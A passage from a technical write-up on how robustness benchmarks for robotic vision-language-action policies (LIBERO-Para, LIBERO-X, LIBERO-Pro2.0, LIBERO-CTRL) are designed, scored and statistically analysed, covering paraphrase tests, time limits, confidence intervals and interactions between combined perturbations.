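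These paraphrases do penalise a policy that ignores the text entirely. It would score about 10% on LIBERO-Goal, far below even the lowest score in the table. But a policy could still pass by matching each paraphrase to one of ten practised tasks, even if it couldn't carry out a new request.

Kim, Kim and colleagues attribute 80% to 96% of failures to planning, because the arm departed from the path the task requires. They attribute the rest to poor execution. They conclude that paraphrasing makes it harder for the policy to identify the task. However, a policy that moved aimlessly would also depart from the required path, as would one that chose the wrong task. Checking whether the arm completed one of the other nine tasks would therefore test their conclusion more directly.

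Results on LIBERO-Para also differ from results on visual changes. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) measured paraphrase scores from 51.2% to 82.2%. OpenPI, which had the highest average on LIBERO-Plus, ranked only fourth on LIBERO-Para.

### When the text disrupts a policy that doesn't need it

Failure under new wording doesn't prove that the policy was using the instruction to choose its task. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) translated LIBERO instructions into nine languages. OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate was 97.1% in English, while its averages for the translations ranged from 50.8% in Arabic to 65.3% in French.

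On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT kept 97.6% in French but only 76.0% in Chinese. It succeeds on that suite with a blank instruction, so an unfamiliar instruction can apparently hurt performance more than a blank one.

*LIBERO-MOR*, a more extreme example, keeps the original instruction and adds one, two or three distracting clauses. With one added clause, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate over all four suites fell from 92.5% to 0.5%, while π0.5 still succeeded in 69.0% of attempts. This drop could come from the format or length of the text, so the tester should also test a harmless clause of the same length.

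### Changing the goal

The cleanest way to test a change of goal is to give the policy different tasks from exactly the same starting state. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* includes a small test like this, Goal-100, with ten starting states for each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. From each state, the policy receives the original instruction, a paraphrase and the instruction for the next task on the list, which makes 300 rollouts if each runs once.

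The tester should check every task's predicates after each rollout, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) does. In one set of its rollouts with swapped instructions, the policy completed the requested task in 28% of them, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. A standard success rate would include only the 28%. The 30% is evidence that the scene overrode the instruction, while the 42% could include failures from both confusion and poor execution.

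Swapping instructions between practised tasks tests whether the policy can choose the right behaviour from those it knows. A new combination, such as moving a familiar object to a destination it never had in training, also tests whether the policy can build a behaviour from familiar parts. A tester should report the two results separately, since π0.5 did far worse on changed tasks than on practised ones in Chen and colleagues' corrected test.

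### Missing and random words

A policy given no instruction, or only random words, has no basis for choosing a task. The tester can learn what the policy does by default, but the success rate doesn't measure its language understanding or robustness.

Colosseum V2 compares these two conditions using a paraphrase and an instruction from another task. Morgan and colleagues report that a paraphrase lowered ACT's success by 0.28 on one-armed tasks and 0.57 on two-armed tasks, compared with 19.16 and 24.0 for π0.5. These figures appear to be percentage points, whereas the 64% that π0.5 lost on two-armed tasks is relative to its success without perturbations.

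ACT received the text through a frozen language encoder, but giving it an instruction from another task barely changed its results. A policy that follows its instructions should stop doing the original task when it is given an instruction for another one, so ACT's small loss under paraphrase isn't evidence of understanding.

π0.5 lost more under the other three conditions than under the paraphrase, which Morgan and colleagues explain by the text's increasing distance from the training data. The 88% it lost on two-armed tasks with another task's instruction is hard to interpret, though. If the simulator still checked for the original task, π0.5 would have lost points even when it tried to follow the new instruction.

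That condition would be a proper goal-changing test if the requested task were possible in the scene and had its own success predicate. For example, a robot told to open a drawer in a scene without one has no correct action to take.

### Ambiguous instructions and the original success predicate

The same scoring problem arises when an instruction leaves out a necessary detail. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must pick up a specified one of two identical black bowls, such as the one on the stove, and put it on the plate. If the tester removes "on the stove", either bowl is a reasonable choice. The original success predicate accepts only one, so a policy that picks a bowl at random and always places it on the plate would score 50%.

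*LIBERO-MOR* creates ambiguous instructions by removing attributes and spatial relations but keeps the original success predicate. It removes each of these details with a probability of 25%, 60% or 92%, depending on the severity level. The table compares the average over the three levels with the average for paraphrases, in per cent. TBD-VLA is a policy that generates actions in blocks.

| Policy | Paraphrase | Ambiguous instruction | Difference (points) |
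|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 59.5 | 59.8 | +0.3 |
| π0.5 | 70.0 | 62.8 | −7.2 |
| UniVLA | 54.0 | 37.3 | −16.7 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 61.5 | 42.2 | −19.3 |
| TBD-VLA | 66.5 | 38.8 | −27.7 |

Paraphrases are a better reference here than the unperturbed runs. Even the mildest brightness change lowers π0.5's score from 97.0% to 74.0%, which suggests that the perturbed runs differ from the unperturbed ones in some way besides brightness.

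The ambiguity test could rank a policy that neglects language above one that uses it. A policy that ignored the instruction and repeated the usual task would lose no points, while a policy that took the other bowl would lose points for a valid action. OpenVLA-OFT appears to be the most robust to ambiguity, but a policy that ignored the instruction would match its score.

Ambiguity may not explain all of the loss. TBD-VLA scored 38.0% at the mildest level and 38.5% at the most severe, even though the probability of removing a detail rose from 25% to 92%. If missing details caused most of its failures, its score should have fallen as more details were removed. Something else about the edited instructions, such as awkward wording, may have disrupted the policy.

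To separate these explanations, the tester can list every valid result for each ambiguous instruction and accept any of them:

*G*(*s*, *ℓ*) = 1 if *g*ᵥ(*s*) = 1 for at least one valid result *v*.

The tester should also record which result the robot chose. A policy that always takes the bowl from the stove would rightly pass, but a separate instruction asking for the other bowl would show whether it can take that one too.

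## Running the test: training data, valid tasks, time limits and number of trials

Once the scenes and instructions are ready, the tester must decide how to train the policies, which altered tasks to keep, how long each attempt may last and how many attempts to run. Any of these choices can change the success rate as much as a perturbation does.

### Reproducing a known score first

Before applying any perturbation, the tester should run the policy on standard LIBERO and compare the result with the published score. Otherwise a fault in the set-up, such as an upside-down camera image or actions in the wrong units, can look like a lack of robustness.

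Sawada and Kasahara ran this check on seven released checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights). Six came within 1.9 points of their published scores. The seventh, SmolVLA, fell 11 points short because its released version had received less training. Sawada and Kasahara therefore measured its drops in performance from the unperturbed score they had obtained themselves. With 2,000 rollouts and a success rate near 95%, chance moves a score by about one point either way, so a gap of much more than two points needs an explanation.

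One such gap appears in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which reports 63.8% for π0 on the unperturbed versions of its eight evaluation tasks. The published average for π0 over all 40 LIBERO tasks is 94.2%. The eight tasks may be harder than average, but this could explain only part of the gap. A 5.8% failure rate over 40 tasks is equivalent to failing every attempt at 2.3 tasks. Even if all of those failures fell on these eight tasks, π0 would still succeed in about 71% of attempts at them. The checkpoint or the set-up probably differed from the one behind the published score, so π0's losses under perturbation in this benchmark are less reliable than those of OpenVLA-OFT, which scored 97.1% unperturbed, the same as its published average.

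A new benchmark has no published scores to reproduce, but the tester can still run a released checkpoint on standard LIBERO through the same code and check that it gets the usual score. If the test involves fine-tuning, the tester can also fine-tune once on the original LIBERO data and make the same check.

### Three choices of training data

| Training before the test | Question it answers | Main risk |
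|---|---|---|
| None: released checkpoints | How robust are these models as published? | The models learned from different data |
| Fine-tuning on a common set | Which model does best after the same demonstrations? | The training settings may favour one model |
| Fine-tuning on the perturbations | Can a model learn to handle these changes? | The gain may not extend to other changes |

Testing released checkpoints takes the fewest resources, but the tester often can't find out what data they were trained on. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reserves eight tasks for evaluation and warns that the released checkpoints may have been trained on them. Policies fine-tuned on the standard LIBERO suites will have been trained on all eight in their unperturbed form.

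Wang and colleagues recorded a common training set of 2,520 demonstrations, covering 600 tasks in 100 kitchen and study scenes. That is about four demonstrations per task, compared with 50 in LIBERO. Operators steered the simulated arm with virtual-reality equipment, and the team discarded recordings with noticeable pauses or roundabout paths. Each scene has six tasks on average, compared with 2.6 in LIBERO by the team's count. Many instructions use colour, size, texture or position to distinguish an object from similar ones in the scene.

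Models given the same demonstrations can still be trained differently. Wang and colleagues followed each model's official configuration, which differed greatly between the two models from Physical Intelligence. They fine-tuned all the weights of π0.5 for 30,000 steps, with 256 training examples per step. They trained π0 for the same number of steps but with only 32 examples per step, an eighth as many, and they updated only a small set of added weights.

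π0.5 scored 65.2% at Level 1, compared with 29.4% for π0. Wang and colleagues attribute π0.5's lead over the other models to its earlier training on internet data and sub-task planning. That may be right, but the difference in fine-tuning could also explain part of the lead over π0. Running π0 with π0.5's settings would show how much of the lead comes from fine-tuning.

### Does trajectory diversity drive generalisation?

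Wang and colleagues also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus, whose training set has more than 20,000 trajectories, about eight times as many as LIBERO-X. The table gives success rates on the LIBERO-X test in per cent.

| OpenVLA-OFT trained on | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| LIBERO-X | 29.0 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 4.2 |

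LIBERO-X concludes that robust generalisation depends mainly on the diversity of trajectories, not just the quantity of data. LIBERO-Plus changes the scenes around movements recorded for the original LIBERO, so its many trajectories contain relatively few distinct movements. Heat maps of the arm's paths show a wider spread for LIBERO-X.

The result is good evidence that 20,000 trajectories can be useless for a test they don't match, but weak evidence about diversity, because the two training sets also differ in their tasks, objects and instructions. Level 1 closely resembles the LIBERO-X training scenes, so the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on them was tested on tasks much like its training tasks, while the other version was tested on mostly new ones. A policy could learn hundreds of ways to put a bowl on a plate and still be unable to put an orange book in the back compartment of a desk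 caddy, because that is a different task.

The time limit, which depends on how quickly people completed the LIBERO-X tasks, may also have widened the gap. A policy that had learned a slower pace from other demonstrators would run out of time. A score as low as 0.9% is also a reason to check that both data sets scale their actions the same way.

To isolate the effect of diversity, a tester would keep the tasks, scenes and number of demonstrations fixed. One training set would contain four nearly identical movements for each task, and the other four clearly different ones. Chen and colleagues came closer to this when they compared repeated movements with mirrored or shifted scenes, and the varied data gave better results.

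### Training on the perturbations themselves

Training a policy on a perturbation usually helps it handle that perturbation, but the improvement may not carry over to another benchmark. Training on LIBERO-Plus data raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 92.8% under that benchmark's camera changes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested a version trained on the same kind of data, called OpenVLA-OFT+, on its own 22 static changes. It averaged 59.2%, while a version trained only on the four original suites averaged 59.3%. With the camera out of position, OpenVLA-OFT+ failed every attempt on the Goal and Long suites. The offsets in this benchmark can affect cameras other than the fixed one, which may be why training on changes to the fixed camera didn't help.

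The same paper fine-tuned π0.5 on 800 perturbed and 800 ordinary demonstrations. The perturbed ones covered five kinds of change, each applied before and during the attempt. On the eight evaluation tasks, average success under those changes rose from 47.9% to 70.1%.

| Kind of change | π0.5 before (%) | π0.5 after (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's pose | 61.9 | 68.8 | 6.9 |
| Destination's pose | 71.0 | 73.2 | 2.1 |
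| Obstacle in the path | 19.8 | 96.3 | 76.5 |
| Camera position | 8.1 | 20.8 | 12.7 |
| Robot's state | 78.7 | 91.7 | 12.9 |

Obstacles account for most of the improvement. Over the other four kinds of change, the average gain is 8.7 points.

The evaluation tasks were less new than the paper's term "unseen" suggests. The 800 ordinary demonstrations include 20 from each of the 40 LIBERO tasks, so the policy was trained on the unperturbed evaluation tasks during the same fine-tuning. The result shows that π0.5 can apply what it learned about an obstacle in one task to another task it was trained on, but not how it would perform with an obstacle in a task missing from its training.

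### Checking that every altered task is possible

An impossible task lowers every policy's success rate, and the rate alone doesn't show that the task was at fault. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that its team reviewed all 1,648 altered tasks in six rounds to remove such tasks. In each round, they ran π0.5 twice on every task and watched the videos, for a total of 19,776 rollouts and more than 82 hours of footage. They checked that the change had taken effect, that the instruction still made sense and that the robot had a feasible path. They then corrected or removed the faulty tasks and ran the review again.

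By watching the videos, reviewers can spot floating objects, blocked drawers and changes that never happened. But if π0.5 fails, they have to judge by eye whether another policy could succeed. One of the benchmark's static changes delays the robot's commands or alters how many actions it carries out before it observes again. Under this change, π0.5 succeeded in 0.8% of attempts, and 14 of the other 16 policies scored 5% or less. X-VLA reached 71.7% and LingBot-VA 86.7%, so most of these attempts were feasible. A reviewer who had seen only the π0.5 videos could easily have rejected the tasks.

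Two runs per round is also a small sample, since a policy that succeeds in 30% of attempts will fail both 49% of the time. If reviewers tend to correct the tasks on which π0.5 fails, the benchmark may gradually become easier for π0.5 than for other policies.

Running one policy also can't reveal faults in how the others connect to the simulator. On the Long suite, LingBot-VA failed every attempt when a functional part of an object, such as its rim or opening, had a new shape, while π0.5 succeeded in 71.7% of attempts. LingBot-VA may have a real weakness there, or its software may not have run properly on those tasks, and finding out which requires examining its own rollouts.

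The best evidence that a task is possible is a recording of a scripted controller, a policy or a person completing it. LIBERO-Pro2.0 requires at least one successful recording for each of its 335 evaluation tasks. Its team also collected 30 trajectories from π0.5, a coding agent and people for each of the 1,313 altered tasks set aside for training.

### A stricter rule for containment

A success predicate can also pass attempts that should fail. In the original LIBERO, the `In` rule often reports success as soon as an object crosses the boundary of a container. A robot can therefore pass while still holding a book above a desk caddy compartment, even if it then drops the book on the table.

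Wang and colleagues use a stricter rule, `ExactIn`, which requires the object to be close to the container's base. An object that has only entered the opening or is balanced on the rim no longer counts as a success.

They also added two rules for books. `UprightOn` requires the book's upward direction to be within about 37 degrees of perpendicular to the surface beneath it. `SideOn` requires the book to lie within 17 degrees of flat.

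LIBERO-X's test set still uses the old, lenient `In` rule in 324 tasks, alongside 530 that use `ExactIn`, so some false successes remain. Mixing the rules also makes groups of tasks harder to compare, because one group may contain more tasks with the lenient rule.

If the simulator saves the position of every object at every step, a tester can measure the effect by applying both rules to the same rollouts, without running the robot again. Attempts that pass `In` but fail `ExactIn` are worth watching on video, since either rule may be wrong.

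### How long an attempt may last

LIBERO gives every task in a suite the same number of control steps, so short tasks get more time than they need. Wang and colleagues instead set each task's limit at 1.1 times the average duration of the human demonstrations. They also tried other limits, and the table shows success rates at Level 1, in per cent, for tasks that involve placing an object.

| Model | Human time | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | No limit |
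|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20.3 | 30.3 | 39.6 | 43.0 |
| π0 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 41.0 | 45.4 |
| X-VLA | 18.3 | 31.0 | 44.7 | 48.8 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 33.2 | 43.6 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| π0.5 | 45.4 | 65.8 | 78.2 | 81.2 |

Extending the time limit by 10% raised π0.5's success by 20.4 points, so many of its attempts must have been nearly finished when time ran out. The limit also affects the ranking. With the limit set to human time, OpenVLA-OFT is slightly ahead of π0, which is slightly ahead of X-VLA. Without a limit, the order is reversed.

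Wang and colleagues contrast the 39.4% average at Level 1 with the scores of around 90% common on LIBERO. Part of this gap comes from the time limit. With a limit of 1.1 times human time, π0.5's placement score is about 30 points below the 96.2% that Sawada and Kasahara measured for it on LIBERO, and without a limit it is 15 points below. Possible causes of the remaining gap include different tasks, different training and the stricter containment rule.

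Even without a time limit, however, π0.5's placement success falls from 81.2% at Level 1 to 28.9% at Level 5, so the limit doesn't explain the decline.

Wang and colleagues chose a tight time limit mainly to keep robots from succeeding by trial and error. They show rollouts in which a robot with more time handles one object after another until it reaches the right one. Such a policy could complete the task without understanding the instruction, so the concern is reasonable in a test of grounding.

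They also report that success levels off beyond 1.3 times human time, and infer that the remaining failures come from faults in perception or reasoning. The Level 1 results for tasks with three or more actions fit this account, as π0.5 succeeds in 31.1% of them at 1.1 times human time and 33.0% without a limit. But at Level 4 its placement success keeps rising, from 23.4% at 1.1 times human time to 30.5% at 1.5 times and 38.0% without a limit. Level 4 includes lookalike objects, so these late successes may come from the searching that Wang and colleagues wanted to exclude. They may also come from second attempts at a difficult grasp.

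A tight limit can't separate those cases, and it fails a robot that goes straight to the right object but moves slowly. Even about half of the human demonstrations would exceed a limit set at human time, if their durations are spread evenly around the average.

A long time limit gives the tester more information if the tester records when the robot completed the task and which object it grasped first in each rollout. The tester can then calculate the success rate for any shorter limit from the same rollouts. Rollouts in which the robot first grasped a wrong object can be counted separately, even if it quickly corrected the mistake.

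### How many trials are enough

Wang and colleagues ran ten trials per task. If a policy succeeds in five of them, its true success rate could easily be 30% or 70%. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the tester repeated the experiment many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval works well for small numbers of trials. With *n* trials, an observed success rate *p* and *z* = 1.96, it runs between

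[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 200 of 400 | 50% | 45% to 55% |

Ten trials are therefore too few to measure the success rate on any single task precisely, although the average over hundreds of tasks can be quite precise. Averages over small groups of tasks are less certain. The LIBERO-X scores for relative distance at Levels 1 to 3 are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 rollouts across ten tasks. With 100 rollouts, the 95% Wilson interval for π0.5's 37% at Level 1 runs from 28% to 47%.

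Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the rollouts are independent. Ten attempts at one task share the same instruction and objects, so a policy that can't grasp a wine bottle will probably fail all ten. In the extreme case, a policy always succeeds on 20 of 40 tasks and always fails on the other 20. Ten trials per task make 400 rollouts, but the repeats add no information, so the interval should be based on 20 successes in 40. It is then 35% to 65%, three times as wide as the one for 400 independent rollouts.

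Most cases lie in between. If *m* is the number of rollouts per task and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two rollouts of the same task, *n* rollouts are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.3, 400 rollouts spread over 40 tasks are worth about 108.

Adding tasks is therefore usually better than adding repeats. Most of the suite scores in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* are multiples of one-sixtieth, which implies 30 attempts at each of two tasks per suite, or a total of 240 attempts at eight tasks across the suites for each kind of change. At *ρ* = 0.3, those 240 attempts give about as much information as 25 independent rollouts. Six attempts at each of 40 tasks would take the same computing time and give as much information as 96.

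### Resampling by task

The tester doesn't need to know *ρ*. A cluster bootstrap estimates the uncertainty directly by drawing whole tasks at random from the results. Sawada and Kasahara use this procedure for each set of 400 configurations:

1. Draw 40 tasks at random from the 40 in the test, with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten configurations of every task drawn.
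3. Calculate the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two success rates.
4. Repeat this 4,000 times.

The interval is then the middle 95% of the 4,000 results. A tester comparing two policies or two conditions should use the same drawn tasks for both, so that a draw with many hard tasks affects both equally.

In four of the comparisons, resampling by task gives intervals about 15% to 50% wider than treating all 400 configurations as independent. The intervals under independence can be calculated from the published figures.

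Resampling by task treats the 40 tasks as a sample of the tasks the robot might receive. If the claim is only about these 40, the tester can keep every task and resample the configurations within each one, which usually gives a narrower interval. With very few tasks, such as the eight in LIBERO-Pro2.0, the bootstrap becomes unreliable, and the tester should report the result for each task.

### When to repeat with new seeds

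OpenVLA-OFT returns the same actions for the same input, so running it again from the same starting state adds little information unless the simulator is random. For π0.5 and two other policies whose actions vary from run to run, Sawada and Kasahara repeated all 8,400 perturbed rollouts with a new random seed and the same starting states and perturbations.

Most of the larger differences held up in the second run, but two smaller ones did not. At the middle severity level, one difference for π0.5 was −7 points in the first run, with an interval from −13.5 to −0.5, and −3 points in the second. For SmolVLA, an interval that excluded zero in the first run included it in the second. The second π0.5 estimate lies well inside the first interval, so the two runs don't contradict each other, but the first run alone would have supported a firmer conclusion than the evidence justified.

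A repeat is therefore most useful when one end of an interval is close to zero, or when the tester wants to interpret individual cases where a policy succeeded under one condition and failed under another. Before seeing the second result, the tester should decide whether to report both runs or pool them.

Using new seeds at test time doesn't measure the variation between training runs. Sendai and colleagues trained one small policy three times, and the results differed by about two points on LIBERO. The spread may well be larger on perturbed tasks. Testing a released checkpoint is enough to support a claim about that checkpoint, but showing that one training set or method is better than another takes several training runs of each, unless the difference is as large as the 28 points between the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT.

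## Comparing levels: what a fall in success does and does not show

After the rollouts, the tester has a success rate for each policy at each level. Subtracting each level's rate from the one before gives the fall in success at that step. From this difference alone, the tester can't attribute the fall to the newly added change, because several causes can produce the same fall.

### Points lost and shares lost

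Wang and colleagues report these success rates for LIBERO-X, in per cent. The last column is the average of the five models.

| Level | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | X-VLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: small shifts | 65.2 | 43.3 | 30.1 | 29.4 | 29.0 | 39.4 |
| 2: larger shifts | 53.2 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 21.9 | 17.6 | 29.6 |
| 3: new layout | 36.0 | 18.7 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 8.8 | 17.0 |
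| 4: new objects | 24.1 | 13.3 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 11.5 |
| 5: rewording | 18.0 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 |

Each step can be measured in two ways. The point drop is the difference between the two levels' success rates, in percentage points. The share lost is that drop divided by the success rate at the previous level.

| Step | Change added | Point drop | Share of remaining success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
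| Level 1 to 2 | Larger shifts | 9.8 | 25% |
| Level 2 to 3 | Rearranged layout | 12.7 | 43% |
| Level 3 to 4 | Changed or unseen objects | 5.5 | 32% |
| Level 4 to 5 | Reworded instructions | 3.3 | 28% |

Rewording the instructions, the change from Level 4 to Level 5, reduces successes by about 28%, slightly more than the 25% or so lost when the objects are moved further between Levels 1 and 2. Wang and colleagues call the drop from rewording modest. In percentage points it is a third of the drop between Levels 1 and 2, but the success rate at Level 4 was already only 11.5%.

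The same is true of four of the five models. The exception, OpenVLA-OFT, loses 39% of its success at the first step and 34% at the last. LIBERO-X reports no confidence intervals for these scores, so a gap as small as 25% to 28% could be due to chance.

The models' shares of the average success rate also change between levels. π0.5 accounts for a third of all successes at Level 1 and 44% at Level 5, so the later averages depend more on that one model.

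Rearranging the layout causes the largest average loss, both in points and as a share of the success remaining before the change. π0.5 also loses more points to the new layout (17.2) than to the new objects (11.9), but as shares of the remaining success, these losses are 32% and 33%, too close to rank.

### Losing more points and keeping more success

The two measures can also rank models differently on robustness. Retention at Level 5 is the success rate at that level divided by the success rate at Level 1.

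| Model | Points lost, Level 1 to 5 | Retention at Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 47.2 | 28% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 33.6 | 22% |
| X-VLA | 26.0 | 14% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 24.8 | 14% |
| π0 | 24.3 | 17% |

π0.5 loses nearly twice as many points as OpenVLA-OFT but keeps twice the share of its success. OpenVLA-OFT starts at 29.0%, so it could not have lost 47 points. A ranking by points lost would put the best model last, although π0.5 has the highest success rate at every level.

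Papers often use a per cent sign for both percentage-point and relative declines. Wang and colleagues report an average decline of 31.2% from Level 1 to Level 5, which is the percentage-point difference between success rates of 39.4% and 8.2%. The relative decline from the Level 1 rate is 79%.

Retention depends on the conditions behind the reference score. On placement tasks with the same scenes, π0.5 keeps 36% of its Level 1 success at Level 4 with the standard time limit, but 47% without a limit. A retention figure from one benchmark is therefore hard to compare with a figure from another that allows more time or starts from easier tasks.

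### When success is already close to zero

A floor effect compresses differences when success is already close to zero. Wang and colleagues list π0.5's results separately for tasks of different lengths, and these results show how the effect begins.

| Actions in the task | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Point drop | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.9 | 59.8 | 11.1 | 16% |
| Two | 56.7 | 40.1 | 16.6 | 29% |
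| Three or more | 31.1 | 21.3 | 9.8 | 32% |

In points, the longest tasks seem the least sensitive to larger shifts. As a share, they are the most sensitive.

On tasks with three or more actions, the other four models score between 0% and 0.9% at Level 1 and between 0% and 0.2% at Level 2. None of them loses more than 0.9 percentage points, while π0.5 loses 9.8. Their smaller losses don't show that they cope better with moved objects, because they had almost no successes to lose.

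Switching to retention doesn't help when success at Level 1 is at or near zero. GR00T falls from 0.9% to zero, so its retention is 0%, but the published percentages are consistent with about 460 rollouts, which makes 0.9% just four successes. For OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which score 0.0% at Level 1, retention is undefined. The tester needs easier tasks or a longer time limit to get a measurable reference success rate, or has to leave these tasks out of the comparison.

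Floor effects also appear at the later levels of the main results. X-VLA falls from third at Level 1 to last at Level 5, but at Level 5 it trails OpenVLA-OFT by 0.1 points and π0 by 1.0. With scores this low, the order of the bottom three models has little meaning.

### How little the last step says about rewording

LIBERO-X never applies rewording alone, and a simple model shows how much this obscures the effect of rewording. Suppose each change breaks a fixed set of cases, whatever else is in the scene, and a case fails if any change present breaks it.

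On average, 3.3% of cases then succeed at Level 4 and fail at Level 5. Rewording must make at least these cases fail. It may also be enough to make any of the cases that had already failed by Level 4 fail, but its effect on them can't be seen. Applied alone to the Level 1 scenes, rewording could therefore lower success by anywhere from 3.3 to 31.2 points (39.4 − 8.2). Even with this convenient assumption, the level scores can't narrow the range further.

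The assumption may also be wrong. A policy might handle a moved bowl and a reworded instruction separately but fail when both changes occur together, in which case neither change alone is the cause.

The changes also aren't matched in size on any common scale. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the policy ABot-M0 scores 96.75% on LIBERO and, without further training, 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. It warns that the kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus differ in difficulty, so comparing their success rates doesn't establish what causes the failures. The same caution applies to LIBERO-X, where a larger drop at the layout level may mean that models handle layouts worse than wording, or that the new layouts are a bigger change than the new wording.

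Wang and colleagues attribute the first drop to memorised pixel patterns and the second to a failure to reason about how objects relate to one another. Both explanations are possible, though a policy that recognised every object correctly but reached badly towards unfamiliar positions would produce similar drops.

### LIBERO-CTRL: the same cases under single and combined changes

LIBERO-CTRL, with its matched single and simultaneous conditions, lets a tester examine how changes combine. Sawada and Kasahara use six kinds of change:

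- camera: the position and angle of the fixed camera
- lighting: the brightness, colour and direction of the light
- robot: the gripper's starting pose
- sensor: noise, blur and compression in the images
- actuation: errors and delays in how the arm carries out commands
- language: paraphrases, which alter vocabulary at the mildest level and the form of the whole sentence at the most severe

Each of the 40 LIBERO tasks is tested from ten starting states, drawn at random and numbered. The ten presets for each kind of change are numbered to match, so preset 1 always goes with starting state 1, and so on. This gives 400 matched configurations per severity level, all fixed before any policy ran. The combined run for each configuration uses exactly the same six presets that were tested one at a time.

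Testing six single conditions and one simultaneous condition takes 7 × 400 = 2,800 rollouts per severity level. The six main policies are π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA, SmolVLA, VLA-JEPA and PredVLA. VLA-JEPA has 2.8 billion parameters and also learns to predict how the scene will develop. PredVLA, which Sawada and Kasahara designed themselves, has 0.68 million parameters. They tested MINERVA separately because it can't receive a paraphrased instruction.

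The 40 tasks share the same ten presets for each measurable kind of change, so despite the large number of configurations, the combined results at each severity level use only ten combinations of camera, lighting, robot, sensor and actuation settings. Resampling by task shows how much the results depend on the tasks, but not how much they depend on those ten combinations.

### Three success rates and the differences between them

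Let *Y*ₐ(*x*) be 1 if the policy succeeds on configuration *x* under change *a* alone, and 0 if it fails. The ordinary success rate under that change, *S*ₐ, is the average of *Y*ₐ over all configurations. Sawada and Kasahara compare three quantities.

The independence prediction multiplies the six single success rates:

*S*_indep = *S*₁ × *S*₂ × … × *S*₆.

It is the share of configurations that would survive each change separately if failures under different changes were independent.

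The observed conjunction, *S*_conj, is the share of configurations that succeeded under each of the six changes applied separately. Simultaneous success, *S*_sim, is the success rate when all six changes are applied together.

The independence prediction can differ a lot from the observed conjunction, the share of cases in which a policy succeeds under both changes when each is tested separately. Suppose the policy succeeds in 75% of cases under each change. The independence prediction is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. If the policy fails in the same quarter of cases under both changes, the observed conjunction is 75%. If the two quarters don't overlap, it is 50%.

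Adding and subtracting *S*_conj splits the gap between prediction and outcome into two parts:

*S*_sim − *S*_indep = (*S*_conj − *S*_indep) + (*S*_sim − *S*_conj) = *D* + *I*.

*D* measures the overlap between the configurations where the policy fails under different single changes. The tester can calculate it without running the simultaneous condition. *I* is the difference that appears when the tester applies all the changes at once.

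*I* is itself a difference between two opposite effects. The *N* configurations fall into four groups:

| | Succeeds with all changes combined | Fails with all changes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds under every change alone | *a* | *b*: emergent failures |
| Fails under at least one change alone | *c*: compensated successes | *d* |

The observed conjunction is (*a* + *b*)/*N*, and simultaneous success is (*a* + *c*)/*N*. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

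*I* = (*c* − *b*)/*N* = *R*_c − *R*_e,

where *R*_c is the rate of compensated successes and *R*_e is the rate of emergent failures. Their sum, *R*_d, is the share of configurations whose outcome changed. If *b* and *c* are equal, *I* is zero however large they are.

### A worked example with six cases

Sawada and Kasahara illustrate the calculation with six made-up cases. Three of the six changes break nothing. The other three break one case each, a different one every time, so their success rates are 5/6. The three quantities are

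- *S*_indep = (5/6)³ = 0.579
- *S*_conj = 3/6 = 0.500
- *S*_sim = 2/6 = 0.333

This gives *D* = 0.500 − 0.579 = −0.079 and *I* = 0.333 − 0.500 = −0.167. *D* is negative because the failures are spread over different cases, so fewer cases succeed under every single change than would be expected if failures were independent.

The value of *I* corresponds to a net loss of one case in six. That could mean one emergent failure and no compensated successes, two emergent failures and one compensated success, or three and two. The number of changed outcomes would be one, three or five respectively, and a tester has to count the four groups case by case to know which it is.

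### Large changes behind a small difference

For the five policies whose results Sawada and Kasahara plot, *D* is positive at every severity level, unlike in the made-up example. For OpenVLA-OFT, it is +4.6 points at the mildest level. Different changes therefore tend to cause failures in the same configurations, as expected if some tasks or starting states are harder. Multiplying single success rates underestimates how many cases succeed under every change applied on its own.

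The table shows selected results as percentages of the 400 configurations. Some of the separate rates for UniVLA and VLA-JEPA are calculated from the other published figures.

| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Changed outcomes | Net difference *I* (points) | 95% interval for *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, middle | 13.50 | 13.75 | 27.25 | +0.25 | −6.00 to +6.51 |
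| UniVLA, mild | 16.50 | 12.50 | 29.00 | −4.00 | −10.00 to +2.25 |
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75 | 8.75 | 18.50 | −1.00 | Includes zero |
| π0.5, middle | 20.25 | 13.25 | 33.50 | −7.00 | −13.50 to −0.50 |
| VLA-JEPA, middle | 22.75 | 11.75 | 34.50 | −11.00 | −19.50 to −2.75 |

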